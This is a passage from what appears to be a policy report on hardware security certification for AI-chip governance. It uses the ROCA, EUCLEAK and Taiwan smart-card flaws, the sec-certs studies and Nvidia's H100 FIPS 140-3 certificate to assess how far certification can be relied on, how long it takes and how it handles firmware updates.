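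The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017. The company confirmed it and notified affected parties, but the warning reached Estonia late. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the delay. In June, an affected Austrian health-care provider issued an incident report to EU members. It named two products of a company that builds on Infineon's chips, but not Infineon itself. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and the report did not make the connection obvious. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before an election in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

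Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began replacing their digital certificates, the signed records that tie a key to a person. Officials had found no sign of misuse by then, according to a blog post, *ROCA* (2017). Microsoft, Google and several computer makers released updates and guidance, according to CRoCS's *Public disclosure* page. These helped users work around the flaw, but the library is often stored in read-only memory, where nobody can correct it after the chip ships. The certification bodies' response is harder to establish, because they do not generally publish the reason when a product's certificate ends early.

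### EUCLEAK: a timing leak in signatures

EUCLEAK (Roche, 2024) is an attack on Infineon's implementation of ECDSA, a widely used method of making digital signatures. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key. Roche found that the duration of one step in Infineon's code varied slightly with the secret number, and that this variation was visible in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised the number with a random mask, but the mask was too short to protect it.

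Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips, recovered the key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to websites. The attacker needs a few minutes with the device and then about a day of computing, which Roche thinks further work could cut to less than an hour. NinjaLab says the attack also requires expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill, and it still advises people to use their YubiKeys. Finding the flaw took much longer than exploiting it. Roche started in early 2022, gave up in the summer of 2023, returned to the problem in 2024 and succeeded that March.

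NinjaLab's list of affected products includes every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7 and every Infineon security microcontroller that runs Infineon's encryption library, including TPMs. NinjaLab does not estimate how many devices are affected. Roche also observed the leak on two newer Infineon chips but had not tested passports, cryptocurrency wallets or cars.

He estimates that the flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5. The slides for Roche's 2025 talk, also called *EUCLEAK*, count 77 certification reports for 18 chips. Many of the reports cover repeat evaluations, and one pair of closely related chips received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does the repeat work, as Brightsight did for Google's H1D3. The 80 evaluations therefore gave far fewer than 80 independent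 chances to catch the error.

The M7892 B11 chip had both flaws. Its certificates run from 2012 to 2020, so the certification body approved it again after ROCA became public, while the leak in its signature code went unnoticed.

Roche's account suggests why evaluators might have overlooked the leak. He knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this type of calculation, and he quotes a 2020 paper that said such calculations were considered safe. Evaluators start from known attacks, and here they would also have seen that Infineon had added a mask. But they could study the implementation, which Roche had to infer from the chip's emissions.

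Roche told Infineon, Yubico (the maker of the YubiKey) and the French and German cybersecurity agencies about the flaw in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version in May. Infineon had a working patch by late July, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published in September.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had certified most of the affected chips, announced that month that the German identity card was not vulnerable. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK* report, some products the BSI had certified apparently needed new certificates with updated software. By March 2025, Roche listed corrected library versions for Infineon's newer chips and TPMs, but none for the oldest family, which includes the chip in the YubiKey he attacked. He had seen no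 public statement from Infineon.

### Faulty random numbers in Taiwan

The flaw in Taiwan's identity cards would have been harder for testers to catch from a small sample. In *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (2013), Bernstein, Chang and colleagues examined more than two million public keys from the national database and calculated the private keys for 184 of them. Of these, 103 shared a prime number with another key, which should never happen by chance.

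The paper's companion web page, also titled *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, traces all 184 keys to one chip model from the Japanese company Renesas. The chip's random number generator often got stuck repeating a short pattern. BSI had certified the chip at EAL4+, and the finished cards had a FIPS 140-2 certificate.

Infineon's library gave every key the same weakness, so a laboratory could have found ROCA in any small batch if it had known what to look for. In Taiwan, fewer than one key in 10,000 was breakable, so a laboratory with a few dozen working samples could easily have missed the fault. Catching that kind of fault requires either continuous checks on the random numbers inside each device or a comparison of keys across the whole population. A regulator that kept a register of AI chips' public keys could make that comparison.

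### What thousands of certificates show

These cases are well known because they were serious, so they are weak evidence of how often certified products fail. Janovsky and colleagues built a tool called sec-certs to study such failures on a larger scale. It downloads the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate, extracts details such as version numbers and assurance requirements, and matches product names against the US government's National Vulnerability Database. When they checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

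About 7% of the certificates (362 of 5,356) matched at least one vulnerability in the database. That is probably an undercount, since the database omits many flaws and often describes affected products poorly. About 59% of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public, although the certified product may have included a patch or excluded the vulnerable part.

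The study also compared assurance requirements with the vulnerabilities that appeared while certificates were valid. Products that met a higher AVA_VAN grade tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.34, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was negligible, at −0.08. This is mild evidence that stricter evaluation helps, although companies that seek high grades may be more careful anyway.

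The comparison also leaves out smart cards, the products most like a root of trust on an AI chip. The database linked only 23 smart-card certificates to any vulnerability, 16 of them to ROCA and 7 to a flaw in chips from another maker, NXP. The number is probably this low because the industry tends to report flaws elsewhere.

Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to certificates for products with known vulnerabilities. Some of the updates show that a certificate can remain technically correct while giving a buyer little information. Several included the claim that the flaw was outside the target of evaluation, but the reasoning was left in a confidential report. One product kept a vulnerable feature, with instructions to users to leave it switched off.

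The tool was most useful for tracing shared parts. It linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those 16. A reference doesn't always mean that one product contains the other, so *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) sorted the references by meaning. It used 400 hand-labelled references to train and test a classifier, which sorted the rest of the 2,712 references among 5,394 products with an error rate of about 10%.

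Researchers found that 62% of smart-card products reused some certified component. The most reused was an Infineon chip with the library that contained the ROCA flaw, on which 77 other products relied directly or indirectly. In November 2023, the ten most reused components supported 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates. Components with more products depending on them also tended to have higher assurance levels. It is sensible to evaluate these components more rigorously, but a flaw that an evaluator misses in one of them can affect many products.

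The researchers then estimated how far a critical flaw might spread. In 15 groups of related products, they checked every reference leading to the most reused component. In about 69% of these references, the product contained the whole component and would probably inherit its flaws. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand.

Relying on old certificates adds to the problem. Germany and the Netherlands require a fresh assessment if a certificate underlying a composite product is more than 18 months old. About this rule, the researchers found that 23% of German smart-card evaluations appeared to break it, compared with 1% of Dutch ones. They could not explain the gap, but noted that some reassessments may never have been published.

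### Did certification fail?

Buyers paid for certified Infineon chips to keep their RSA private keys secret, but a flaw in how the chips generated those keys let outsiders calculate them without physical access to the chips. The chips' resistance to probing and perturbation gave no protection against this. An attacker with $76 could do it without the skills or equipment that a high assurance level is supposed to demand.

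EUCLEAK fits better with the view that certification makes attacks harder but misses particular errors. The attacker needs physical access, and an experienced specialist worked intermittently for more than two years to develop the method. The attack's difficulty may be partly due to evaluation, which pushes chipmakers to remove easier weaknesses before a product goes on sale. Outsiders cannot see the flaws that laboratories caught, so public failures make the process look worse than it is.

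But the cases cannot show how much of the difficulty came from certification, because none of these studies compares the chips with similar ones that had never been evaluated. Infineon might have built the same defences anyway to satisfy its customers.

On balance, the evidence suggests that evaluation makes already known attacks harder to carry out. This is limited reassurance for a governance mechanism, because Infineon's errors were in key generation and signatures, the functions that such a mechanism needs most. A certificate at AVA_VAN.5 is reasonable evidence that a competent team looked for weaknesses in these functions, but a system that relies on the certificate still needs a plan for weaknesses the team missed.

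### One flaw in a fleet of AI chips

Suppose that every AI chip in a location or licensing scheme used the same certified root of trust, and that its library had a flaw like ROCA. Giving each chip its own key would offer limited protection, because the same faulty code would have generated every key. An attacker could work out a chip's private key from its public key alone, which a regulator needs to check the chip's signatures. The owner could then forge location replies or workload counts on any computer. Nemec and colleagues describe the same danger for TPMs, where recovering the manufacturer-installed key undermines attestation.

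Breaking each chip's 2,048-bit key would still cost about $20,000 on average in rented computing at 2017 prices, or $20 million for 1,000 chips. An owner with its own computers would spend around $470 on electricity per key, or about $470,000 for 1,000 chips. The researchers did not test GPUs, which the owner of an AI data centre would have in large numbers.

Exploiting a flaw like EUCLEAK would require someone to take measurements from each chip. At ten minutes per chip, 1,000 chips would take about a week of continuous work. Someone who borrows another person's YubiKey has to open the case and repair it before the owner notices, but a company attacking its own chips would need to hide the damage only if inspectors visit. The signal might be harder to measure next to a large processor that uses a lot of power.

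If such a flaw were discovered, the regulator would have poor choices. If it stopped trusting the affected chips, location verification would stop working across the fleet, and a licensing scheme might shut down companies that had done nothing wrong. If it kept trusting them, it could not tell a genuine reply from a forged one. Estonia could block its cards and rely on citizens to renew them, because citizens wanted cards that worked. Owners of AI chips may not have that incentive. Even a software fix would create a dilemma like the one in the summer of 2024, when Infineon's certified library was vulnerable and its corrected library had no certificate.

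Anyone can recognise a key weakened by ROCA in microseconds, so a regulator with a register of public keys could identify every affected chip at once, although an attacker with the same list could too. EUCLEAK leaves no detectable sign in the public keys, so the regulator would need a record of which version of the library each chip used. It would also have to be among the first to hear of a flaw, whereas Estonia learned of ROCA about seven months after Infineon did.

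Nemec and colleagues recommend removing the single point of failure by having two or more independent implementations generate and use a key together. For an AI chip, this could mean accepting a signature only when components from two makers had both contributed to it, so an owner would have to defeat both components. Such methods require changes to existing protocols, and some are slow on small chips. The regulator would also have to check that the components were independent, since different certified chips can contain the same library, as Estonia found.

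## FIPS 140-3 and the certificate of Nvidia's H100

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from the Hopper generation, has a security certificate from a North American government scheme that tests encryption products against FIPS 140-3, the current US government standard. O'Gara and colleagues suggested modelling audits of governance mechanisms on this family of standards, so the H100 is a useful test of how far the existing rules go. The scheme has a mixed record. Under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, it certified Taiwan's flawed identity cards and products containing Infineon's ROCA flaw.

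### How the program validates a product

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Cryptographic Module Validation Program jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use validated products, which gives vendors a strong reason to take part. According to NIST's regularly updated web page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the program has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are active. It began testing against FIPS 140-3 in September 2020. The older FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to "historical" status on 21 September 2026, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*.

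A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware inside a boundary that the vendor defines. It can be a small part of a product. For example, atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of validated modules, has a separate entry for a Qualcomm random number generator. wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 available now* says that the company drew its encryption library's boundary around the algorithms alone, and that most bugs turn up outside it. A small boundary benefits the vendor, because the laboratory has less to test and the vendor can fix everything else without changing the certificate. A regulator would want a wider boundary that included everything an owner might attack.

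The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the product, and the program's reviewers know little about it until the laboratory submits its report. NIST's *IUT List*, which names the modules in testing, states that the program has no detailed information about them and does not know when the test reports will arrive. Review starts once the report is submitted. If the reviewers accept it, they issue a certificate for particular versions of the hardware and firmware. In NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025), the US and Canadian governments validate the "testing results" of the listed modules, which is narrower than endorsing the products.

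Part of the testing checks the module's encryption algorithms. The module computes outputs for a set of inputs, and the tester compares them with the correct answers. ExecutiveBiz reports that Thales, a French maker of security hardware, passed such tests for three algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. The method works well for calculations with one right answer, but key generation is not one of them. Keys with the ROCA flaw still encrypted and signed correctly.

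Random numbers therefore need their own test. The laboratory collects raw output from the module's source of randomness and estimates its min-entropy, which measures how hard the next value is to guess. A source has $H$ bits of min-entropy per sample if even the likeliest next value comes up with probability at most $2^{-H}$. The module must also keep checking the source while in use. One standard check raises an alarm after $C$ identical samples in a row. From any given starting point, a healthy source produces such a run with probability at most $2^{-H(C-1)}$, so a designer who will accept a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$ sets

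$$C = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{-\log_2 \alpha}{H} \right\rceil$$

With one bit of min-entropy per sample and a false-alarm probability of about one in a million ($2^{-20}$), the check raises an alarm after 21 identical samples in a row. A generator that repeats a short pattern, as the one in Taiwan's cards did, could pass this check. A second check tests whether any value occurs too often.

The laboratory's test report stays confidential, but the vendor must publish a security policy that sets out the module's boundary, its services and what operators must do to keep it secure. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) is 73 pages long. An outsider can learn a good deal from such a policy about how to use a module, but much less about how hard anyone tried to break it.

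### The four levels

FIPS 140-3 divides its requirements into eleven areas, including physical security, authentication, self-tests and key handling. A module gets a level from 1 to 4 in each area that applies to it, and the lowest of these becomes its overall level. One of Apple's entries in atsec's list is labeled "SL2/PHY3", which probably means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

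| Level | Physical protection | Abnormal voltage and temperature | Authentication of operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No requirement | None required |
| 2 | An opaque exterior and tamper evidence, such as a coating or seals | No requirement | By role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; opening a cover or door must erase unprotected secrets | Either sensors that react, or tests showing that the module fails safely | By individual identity |
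| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, followed by immediate erasure, or a coating that an attacker cannot remove without wrecking the module | Sensors that react | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

Level 2 mainly requires tamper evidence, although the exterior must also hide the circuits from view. The module does not have to react to an attack, so an attacker who doesn't care about leaving marks can open it and spend as long as necessary working on what is inside.

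Level 3 adds a requirement that a device with a removable lid have a circuit that erases the keys when the lid comes off. The maker of a chip sealed in hard resin can instead meet the requirement by using material that is likely to destroy the circuits when an attacker removes it. A regulator that asked for "Level 3" might therefore expect chips that erase their keys under attack, but get chips that are only difficult to open. Makers of hardware security modules, the devices in which banks and governments keep their most important keys, often aim for Level 3, as Utimaco did.

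Level 4 is for devices used in places where nothing else protects them. It also covers attackers who try to cause errors by pushing a device outside its normal operating range. At Level 3, the vendor can choose between sensors and tests to address such attacks. A Level 4 module must detect abnormal voltage or temperature and respond by shutting down or erasing its secrets. The vendor must also explain how the module withstands deliberately induced faults.

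### IBM's Level 4 coprocessor

IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are cards that plug into a server and hold sensitive keys, such as the ones banks use to check customers' PINs. The IBM 4758, from the late 1990s, was the first device to reach Level 4, under the original version of the standard. IBM wrapped its circuit board in a fine conductive mesh and sealed it in resin, so that drilling or cutting into the package would disturb the mesh. Other sensors watched for abnormal temperature, voltage and radiation. If any sensor was triggered, the card erased its keys. A battery kept the sensors running while the card was unplugged, so a thief could not disable them by removing the card from the server.

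This is much closer than Level 2 to what a governance mechanism needs, but it risks false alarms. The card would destroy its secrets if someone let the battery run flat or let the card get too cold in transit.

Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge nevertheless got keys out of a 4758 in 2001. They exploited a weakness in the commands of IBM's banking software, which ran on the card, without tampering with the enclosure. The attack needed permissions that a bank would give only to certain employees. The Level 4 validation covered only the hardware and the lowest layers of software, so the certificate remained accurate. IBM later changed the banking software. An AI chip could fail in the same way if its licence-checking software had a flaw that an owner could exploit through ordinary commands, because a Level 4 enclosure would not detect the attack.

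### What the H100's certificate covers

Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the chip passed at Level 2, under certificate 5446. Corsec is a consultancy that helps companies get certified, and Nvidia was its client. The H100 was in testing in February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, and the numbering of other certificates suggests that approval came around the end of July 2026. Corsec describes the result as third-party confirmation that the chip meets "rigorous government security requirements". This is a fair description of the process, but a regulator can't tell from it which parts of the chip the requirements applied to.

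The announcement does not specify the module's boundary, which the security policy defines. Nvidia sells the H100 as a processor and 80 gigabytes of memory in a single package, mounted on a larger board, so "H100" could refer to the board, the package or one security component inside the processor. Nvidia's next candidate, which sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* lists as the "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module", is probably only a security controller inside the company's Vera processor.

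The module's boundary matters because a governance mechanism would depend on several parts of an H100. If the module is only a security controller, the certificate could support a claim that the chip keeps its signing key safe, but it would provide little evidence about the circuits that do the AI calculations or about a counter that measured their use. A wider boundary would include more of those circuits, but they would still have to meet only the standard's requirements for cryptographic modules.

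Level 2 sets a minimum for physical protection. If the validation included physical security, as it does for hardware, tampering with the module must leave signs, and its circuits must be hidden from view. Its physical rating could be higher than its overall level, as Apple's appears to be. But Level 2 alone does not imply that the H100 erases its keys when someone opens it.

It also matters which services a certificate covers. A validated module must at least report its version and status, run self-tests, perform approved cryptographic functions and provide a way to erase its keys. Nvidia's release notes describe a session between the H100 and the rest of the computer that is encrypted with AES-GCM, a standard method. A regulator would be more interested in the function that signs attestations. If the security policy does not list that function among the approved services, the certificate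 does not cover it, just as Google's H1D3 certificate leaves out some functions that are physically on the chip.

The erasure requirement suits a bank that wants to wipe a device before throwing it away, but it could let the owner of an AI chip make the chip impossible to trace by wiping the key that identifies it. A governance mechanism would have to keep that key out of the owner's reach or stop the chip from working without it. Nvidia could probably do either, but the standard gives it no reason to.

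### The owner as a trusted operator

FIPS 140-3 relies on operators to look after the module, following a security policy that covers how to set it up and, where tamper evidence matters, what to inspect. One of these operators, the crypto officer, manages keys and configuration. This is sensible in most organisations, because the people who bought the module want it to protect their data. On an AI chip with a governance mechanism, the crypto officer would normally work for the chip's owner, so the person responsible for reporting a broken seal could be the person who broke it.

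Operators can also choose not to use a protection. Many modules have several modes, and the certificate applies only to the approved mode. Similarly, the H100's confidential computing feature, which protects data while the chip is processing it, has a setting that switches it off entirely (NAND Research, 2024). A customer who wants privacy has no reason to switch it off, but an owner might want to switch off a governance mechanism. Such a mechanism would need a mode that the owner could not leave, or an outside service that treated a chip in any other mode as non-compliant.

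The best argument that the H100 already deals with hostile owners comes from confidential computing. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes protecting a customer's data from the owners and operators of the computers that process it. The chip has a root of trust with a key that Nvidia fixes in the hardware. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and hardware prevents changes to the firmware between restarts. The customer's software can request an attestation from the chip before sending any data. Location verification or licensing could use all of these functions.

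The customer's software encrypts data and places it in a shared area of memory. The H100 copies the data into its own memory, decrypts it, and returns the results in encrypted form. The cloud operator can see the shared area but can't read the data in it. This protects customers from an operator that might try to look at their data, so they have a strong incentive to check that it works.

The protection is harder to rely on when the owner and the customer are the same company, because nobody on site then wants the chip to keep secrets from its owner. According to Nertney, the H100 also depends on a central processor with its own confidential computing features, made by Intel or AMD or based on Arm's designs. The H100's certificate does not cover those processors. Nertney is confident that a buyer can detect meaningful changes made to the hardware before it reaches the data centre, but an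 attack on a governance mechanism would usually start after delivery.

Nvidia has at least been strengthening this part of its chips for several generations. Nertney describes firmware authentication on the V100, then encrypted firmware on the T4, then a separate microcontroller on Ampere products that checked whether Nvidia had withdrawn a firmware version. A governance mechanism could build on that work. But the white paper is Nvidia's account of its own design, and the certificate confirms only the parts of that account that the laboratory tested.

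### Location and usage limits

FIPS 140-3 has no requirements for location. A laboratory could check the signature on a chip's reply to a landmark, but the standard does not require it to verify that the timing was accurate or the calculated distance sound. A chip in the wrong country could therefore satisfy every requirement of the standard, as could a working module whose owner refused to connect it to the network.

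The certificate could help with more of the mechanism for renewable licensing, because checking the issuer's signature and protecting the number that stops an owner from reusing an old licence are both cryptographic services. The meter that counts clock cycles and the throttle that slows the chip are not cryptographic services, so a laboratory could find that the module correctly rejected a forged licence without learning whether the chip then stopped. Verified workload reports have the same weakness, because a false count can carry a valid signature.

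Federal buyers wanted to know whether the chip's encryption met their rules, so these gaps are not a flaw in Nvidia's certificate. A regulator would have to write the missing requirements and persuade someone to test them.

### Fixed tests and open-ended attacks

FIPS 140-3 differs most from smart-card certification in how the laboratory decides that a product is secure. It uses conformance testing. The standard lists what a module must do, a companion standard lists how to check each requirement, and the laboratory carries out the checks. Some checks are physical, such as trying to get past a seal without leaving a mark. A module passes when it meets every requirement that applies at its level.

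At AVA_VAN.5, Common Criteria evaluators also search for attacks that no list specifies. Brightsight chose how to attack the H1D3 based on what it found in the design. A regulator cannot determine from a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 result how many points an attack on the H100 would score.

The gap is clearest for side channels. The standard covers attacks that read secrets from power consumption or emissions, but when the program started using it in 2020, NIST had not approved any metrics for deciding which products passed. A flaw like EUCLEAK would therefore have had to be found some other way. Common Criteria laboratories had side-channel tests but still missed EUCLEAK.

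Conformance testing is useful for governance because two laboratories working from the same list should reach similar results, and a government that distrusts one of them can ask another to repeat the checks. The smart-card points system depends more on judgement. FIPS 140-3 is also stricter about cryptography. Its approved services can use only approved algorithms with adequate key lengths, whereas the H1D3 evaluation did not rate the strength of the algorithms.

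The H100's certification is also evidence against one of the simpler objections to certifying AI chips, that they are too large and change too quickly for a formal scheme. Nvidia had to define a boundary, document what was inside it and let an independent laboratory test it, and two governments then reviewed the results. Nvidia has some experience with Common Criteria too. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records a Dutch certificate for the company's software for cars, with a vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.3, two grades below the H1D3's.

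Thales builds one certified module, the Luna T7, into a plug-in card, a network appliance, a cloud service and a key-management product, according to ExecutiveBiz. An AI chipmaker could similarly put one validated security component into several accelerators, though each accelerator would still need something like a composite evaluation.

A regulator could ask for both kinds of certificate, using FIPS 140-3 for the algorithms and random numbers and Common Criteria for resistance to attack. This would probably catch more errors than either scheme alone, although neither caught the ROCA flaw.

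## Certification time against yearly chip releases

A certificate is of little use to a regulator if it arrives when the chip it covers is close to retirement. Nvidia now announces new AI chips about once a year, but the H100 received a FIPS 140-3 certificate more than four years after it was announced. Part of that delay came from the certification process and part from Nvidia's timing.

### The H100's timeline

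| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100 |
| October 2022 | Computer makers begin shipping systems that contain it |
| 22 February 2024 | Date of the H100's entry on NIST's list of modules under test |
| March 2024 | Nvidia announces Blackwell, the next generation |
| March 2025 | Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra, an improved version |
| Mid-September 2025 or later | The H100 is still under test |
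| January 2026 | Nvidia launches the Rubin generation |
| 25 July 2026 | Reviewers are considering the laboratory's answers to their comments |
| 28 July to 5 August 2026 | The H100 gets its certificate |

The last date is an estimate because Corsec announced the H100's certificate, number 5446, without a date. atsec dates certificate 5445 to 28 July and certificate 5461 to 5 August. The H100 got its certificate about 52 months after Nvidia announced the chip, 45 months after the first systems shipped and 29 months after the date on the under-test list.

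If O'Gara and colleagues are right that AI chips work for around three years, the first H100s wore out before the H100 received its certificate. NIST normally keeps a newly validated module on its active list for five years, so the H100 could stay there until 2031.

These figures are a poor guide to how fast certification could be. Sixteen months passed between the first shipments and the listing, and Nvidia had little commercial reason to hurry, since it was selling the chip in large numbers without a certificate. Most of the later delay came before the government review. A sec-certs snapshot from mid-September 2025 or later still shows the H100 under test, so the laboratory took at least 19 of the 29 months to submit its report, leaving at most ten and a half months for the review. Vendors would probably start much earlier if a regulator banned sales of uncertified chips.

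### What the queue measures

A module starts on the under-test list and moves to the Modules In Process list when the laboratory submits its report. NIST's *Modules In Process* defines the stages. "CMVP" in the status names stands for the Cryptographic Module Validation Program.

| Status | Who has to act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Under test | Laboratory and vendor | The laboratory tests the module and writes its report |
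| Cost Recovery | Laboratory and NIST's billing office | NIST waits for its fee |
| Pending Resubmission | Laboratory | The laboratory answers comments from a quick first check |
| Pending Review | Program | The report waits until reviewers have time |
| Review | Program | Reviewers read the report and collect their comments |
| Comment Resolution – Lab | Laboratory | The laboratory answers the comments and may run more tests |
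| Comment Resolution – CMVP | Program | Reviewers decide whether the answers are good enough |
| Finalization | Both | After a last check, the program assigns a certificate number |

The time a module spends on these lists is a poor measure of how much work anyone did on it. NIST calls the under-test list a "marketing service" for vendors. A module can go on it once the vendor has a contract and the laboratory has the module and its documents, even if nobody works on them for months. Vendors can also choose to stay off both lists.

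On 23 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 183 modules and displayed 174 of them. The program's reviewers had to act next on 105 of those, and laboratories on 65. Waiting times varied widely. A kernel module from the software company DigiCert went from Pending Review to Finalization in 81 days in the spring of 2026, according to sec-certs. One from the memory maker SK hynix had been in Pending Review since August 2025. The reviewers may not have caused that delay, because a module cannot leave this stage until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee.

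Total listing times can be misleading. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* lists Google's Inline Crypto Engine as under test for at least 683 days, from the first sighting in December 2023 to the last in October 2025. That count includes gaps of about four and a half months and two months, and it combines Google's module with an Intel module of the same name.

The 1,177 days that sec-certs gives for the other module, a Google module that protects data on its way to storage drives, are even less informative, because they count a 721-day gap between two listings as waiting time. The module reached Finalization under FIPS 140-2 in May 2022, after about ten months, and then left the list, probably because it had its certificate. An entry with the same name appeared under FIPS 140-3 in April 2024.

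A later entry for the storage module, on the sec-certs under-test snapshot, is dated 31 July 2025. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows that a Google module of the same name had reached Finalization by 25 July 2026. If both records concern the same submission, testing and review together took about a year. This is well under half the time the H100 took, but the module is probably a small part of a larger chip.

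Nvidia may be speeding up too. The Vera PSC, the security controller in its Vera processor, entered the review queue on 21 August 2026, about seven months after the processor's launch, while the H100's report reached the reviewers at least 42 months after that chip's announcement. The Vera PSC spent four days in Cost Recovery and 22 in Pending Review, according to sec-certs, and was still in Review on 6 November.

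The Nvidia module was no longer among those NIST displayed on 23 November. It may have received its certificate, it may be one of the nine hidden entries, or Nvidia may have withdrawn it. NIST's two lists showed no other Nvidia module that month.

### Has NIST shortened the queue?

The wait for review was around nine months in September 2020, according to atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2020). The change of standard to FIPS 140-3 worsened the delays. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. On 21 February, the CMVP responded by offering provisional validation to FIPS 140-3 modules submitted before 1 January 2024. The H100 did not qualify because its laboratory had not yet submitted a report.

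Certificates now come out much faster. NIST (2025) dates number 5051 to 5 August 2025, exactly a year before number 5461, so the program issued about 410 certificates in that year. In a queue of steady length, the average wait $W$ is the number of modules waiting, $Q$, divided by the number that leave each year, $r$. With 200 modules in the queue,

$$W = \frac{Q}{r} = \frac{200}{410} \approx 0.49 \text{ years},$$

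or about six months. The queue has in fact been getting shorter, from 245 modules on 25 July 2026 to 196 on 22 August, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, and 183 on 23 November. Individual waits also vary too much for a vendor to plan around the average. A further 226 modules were still under test in late November.

The retirement of FIPS 140-2 certificates on 21 September 2026 gave vendors a reason to resubmit their products, but no surge is visible around the deadline. The queue held 202 modules that day, according to sec-certs.

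NIST has also automated part of the testing. Laboratories can exchange test inputs and results for encryption algorithms with its servers, and a NIST project aims to extend this to more of the evidence in a module's report. Automation could save time on checks that have a fixed right answer. It would help much less with the slow part of evaluating a governance mechanism, in which specialists look for ways to attack the hardware.

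### Fixing a certified product

NIST's entry for one certified security module specifies a hardware version and firmware 1.0.1. If the vendor releases firmware 1.0.2 to repair a flaw inside the module's boundary, customers who install it are running a version that no laboratory has tested. NIST treats encryption by an unvalidated module as no protection at all, so a US federal agency may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that is not validated.

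The problem is worse for a governance mechanism. If a regulator required every AI chip to run certified firmware, an owner who wanted to exploit a flaw could cite the rule to refuse the repair. But if the regulator ordered owners to install each repair at once, most chips would run uncertified firmware most of the time. Petrie and colleagues suggest compulsory updates at intervals such as three months, which is shorter than the average wait for review. Even with a review as quick as DigiCert's, each version would be certified for only about ten days before the next one replaced it, and that ignores the time for testing.

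A narrow boundary like wolfSSL's avoids some of this for an encryption library. But in a licensing scheme, the code that checks licences is likely to need repairs, and it is also one of the parts the regulator most wants a laboratory to examine.

A better option is for the laboratory to evaluate the update process along with the product. It would check who can approve new firmware, how the chip verifies it and whether an owner can return to an old version. The EU's Common Criteria scheme has such rules, which let a vendor release certain urgent repairs before the new version is fully evaluated. The US program likewise has a shorter route for modules whose vendors have fixed a published vulnerability. A regulator could accept an urgent repair for a limited period, say six months, and withdraw approval from the flawed version immediately. The regulator would be trusting the chipmaker during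 that period, and a bad update could weaken every chip at once.

### Certifying the root of trust once

Much of an AI chip changes with each generation, but the component that holds its keys and checks its firmware does not have to. If a chipmaker kept it the same, a laboratory could examine it once and concentrate on the rest of the chip in later evaluations. NIST's November list already includes "sub-chip" security components from the memory makers Micron, Kioxia and Samsung.

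Common Criteria has a precedent at a higher level of attack resistance. The American company Rambus licenses circuit designs to other chipmakers. Its AES cores, which encrypt data and are protected against side-channel attacks and induced faults, hold a certificate from TÜV Rheinland (2022). Brightsight evaluated them, as it did Google's H1D3, and they met the same requirements, including AVA_VAN.5. The certificate runs from July 2022 to July 2027, long enough to cover five yearly generations of chips.

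However, an encryption core is not a root of trust, because it does not by itself decide which firmware may run or sign replies to location challenges. The certificate also applies only to the exact version and configuration evaluated. A circuit's leakage through side channels depends partly on its layout and manufacturing process, both of which can change between generations of AI chips. A laboratory would probably have to repeat at least the leakage measurements whenever a chipmaker moved the core to a new process.

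Caliptra is closer to what a governance mechanism needs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began this open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors. It checks firmware when the chip starts and supports attestation. Anyone can inspect the published design, which would be valuable to a state that does not trust Nvidia or an American laboratory. Several chipmakers could also share the cost of a thorough review. But inspecting the design does not show whether a factory's chips match it, and a mistake in the design could affect every competing chip that used it, just as Infineon's library spread the ROCA flaw to the products that used it.

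Reusing a component's certification depends on composite evaluation. The laboratory that tested the component provides a summary of its results and any conditions on using the component. A second laboratory checks that the new chip meets those conditions, then attacks the connections between the component and the rest of the chip. On an AI chip, the second laboratory would need to establish that the meter's readings reach the root of trust unaltered and that the throttle carries out the root of trust's commands.

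Reusing earlier evaluation work could save substantial time, but the rules limit how long a laboratory can rely on it. Under the 18-month rule in Germany and the Netherlands, a chipmaker with yearly releases would have to pay to have an unchanged root of trust reassessed at least once every two generations. This is sensible because attack methods improve, and reassessment should still be quicker than starting again.

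### Starting before the chip is finished

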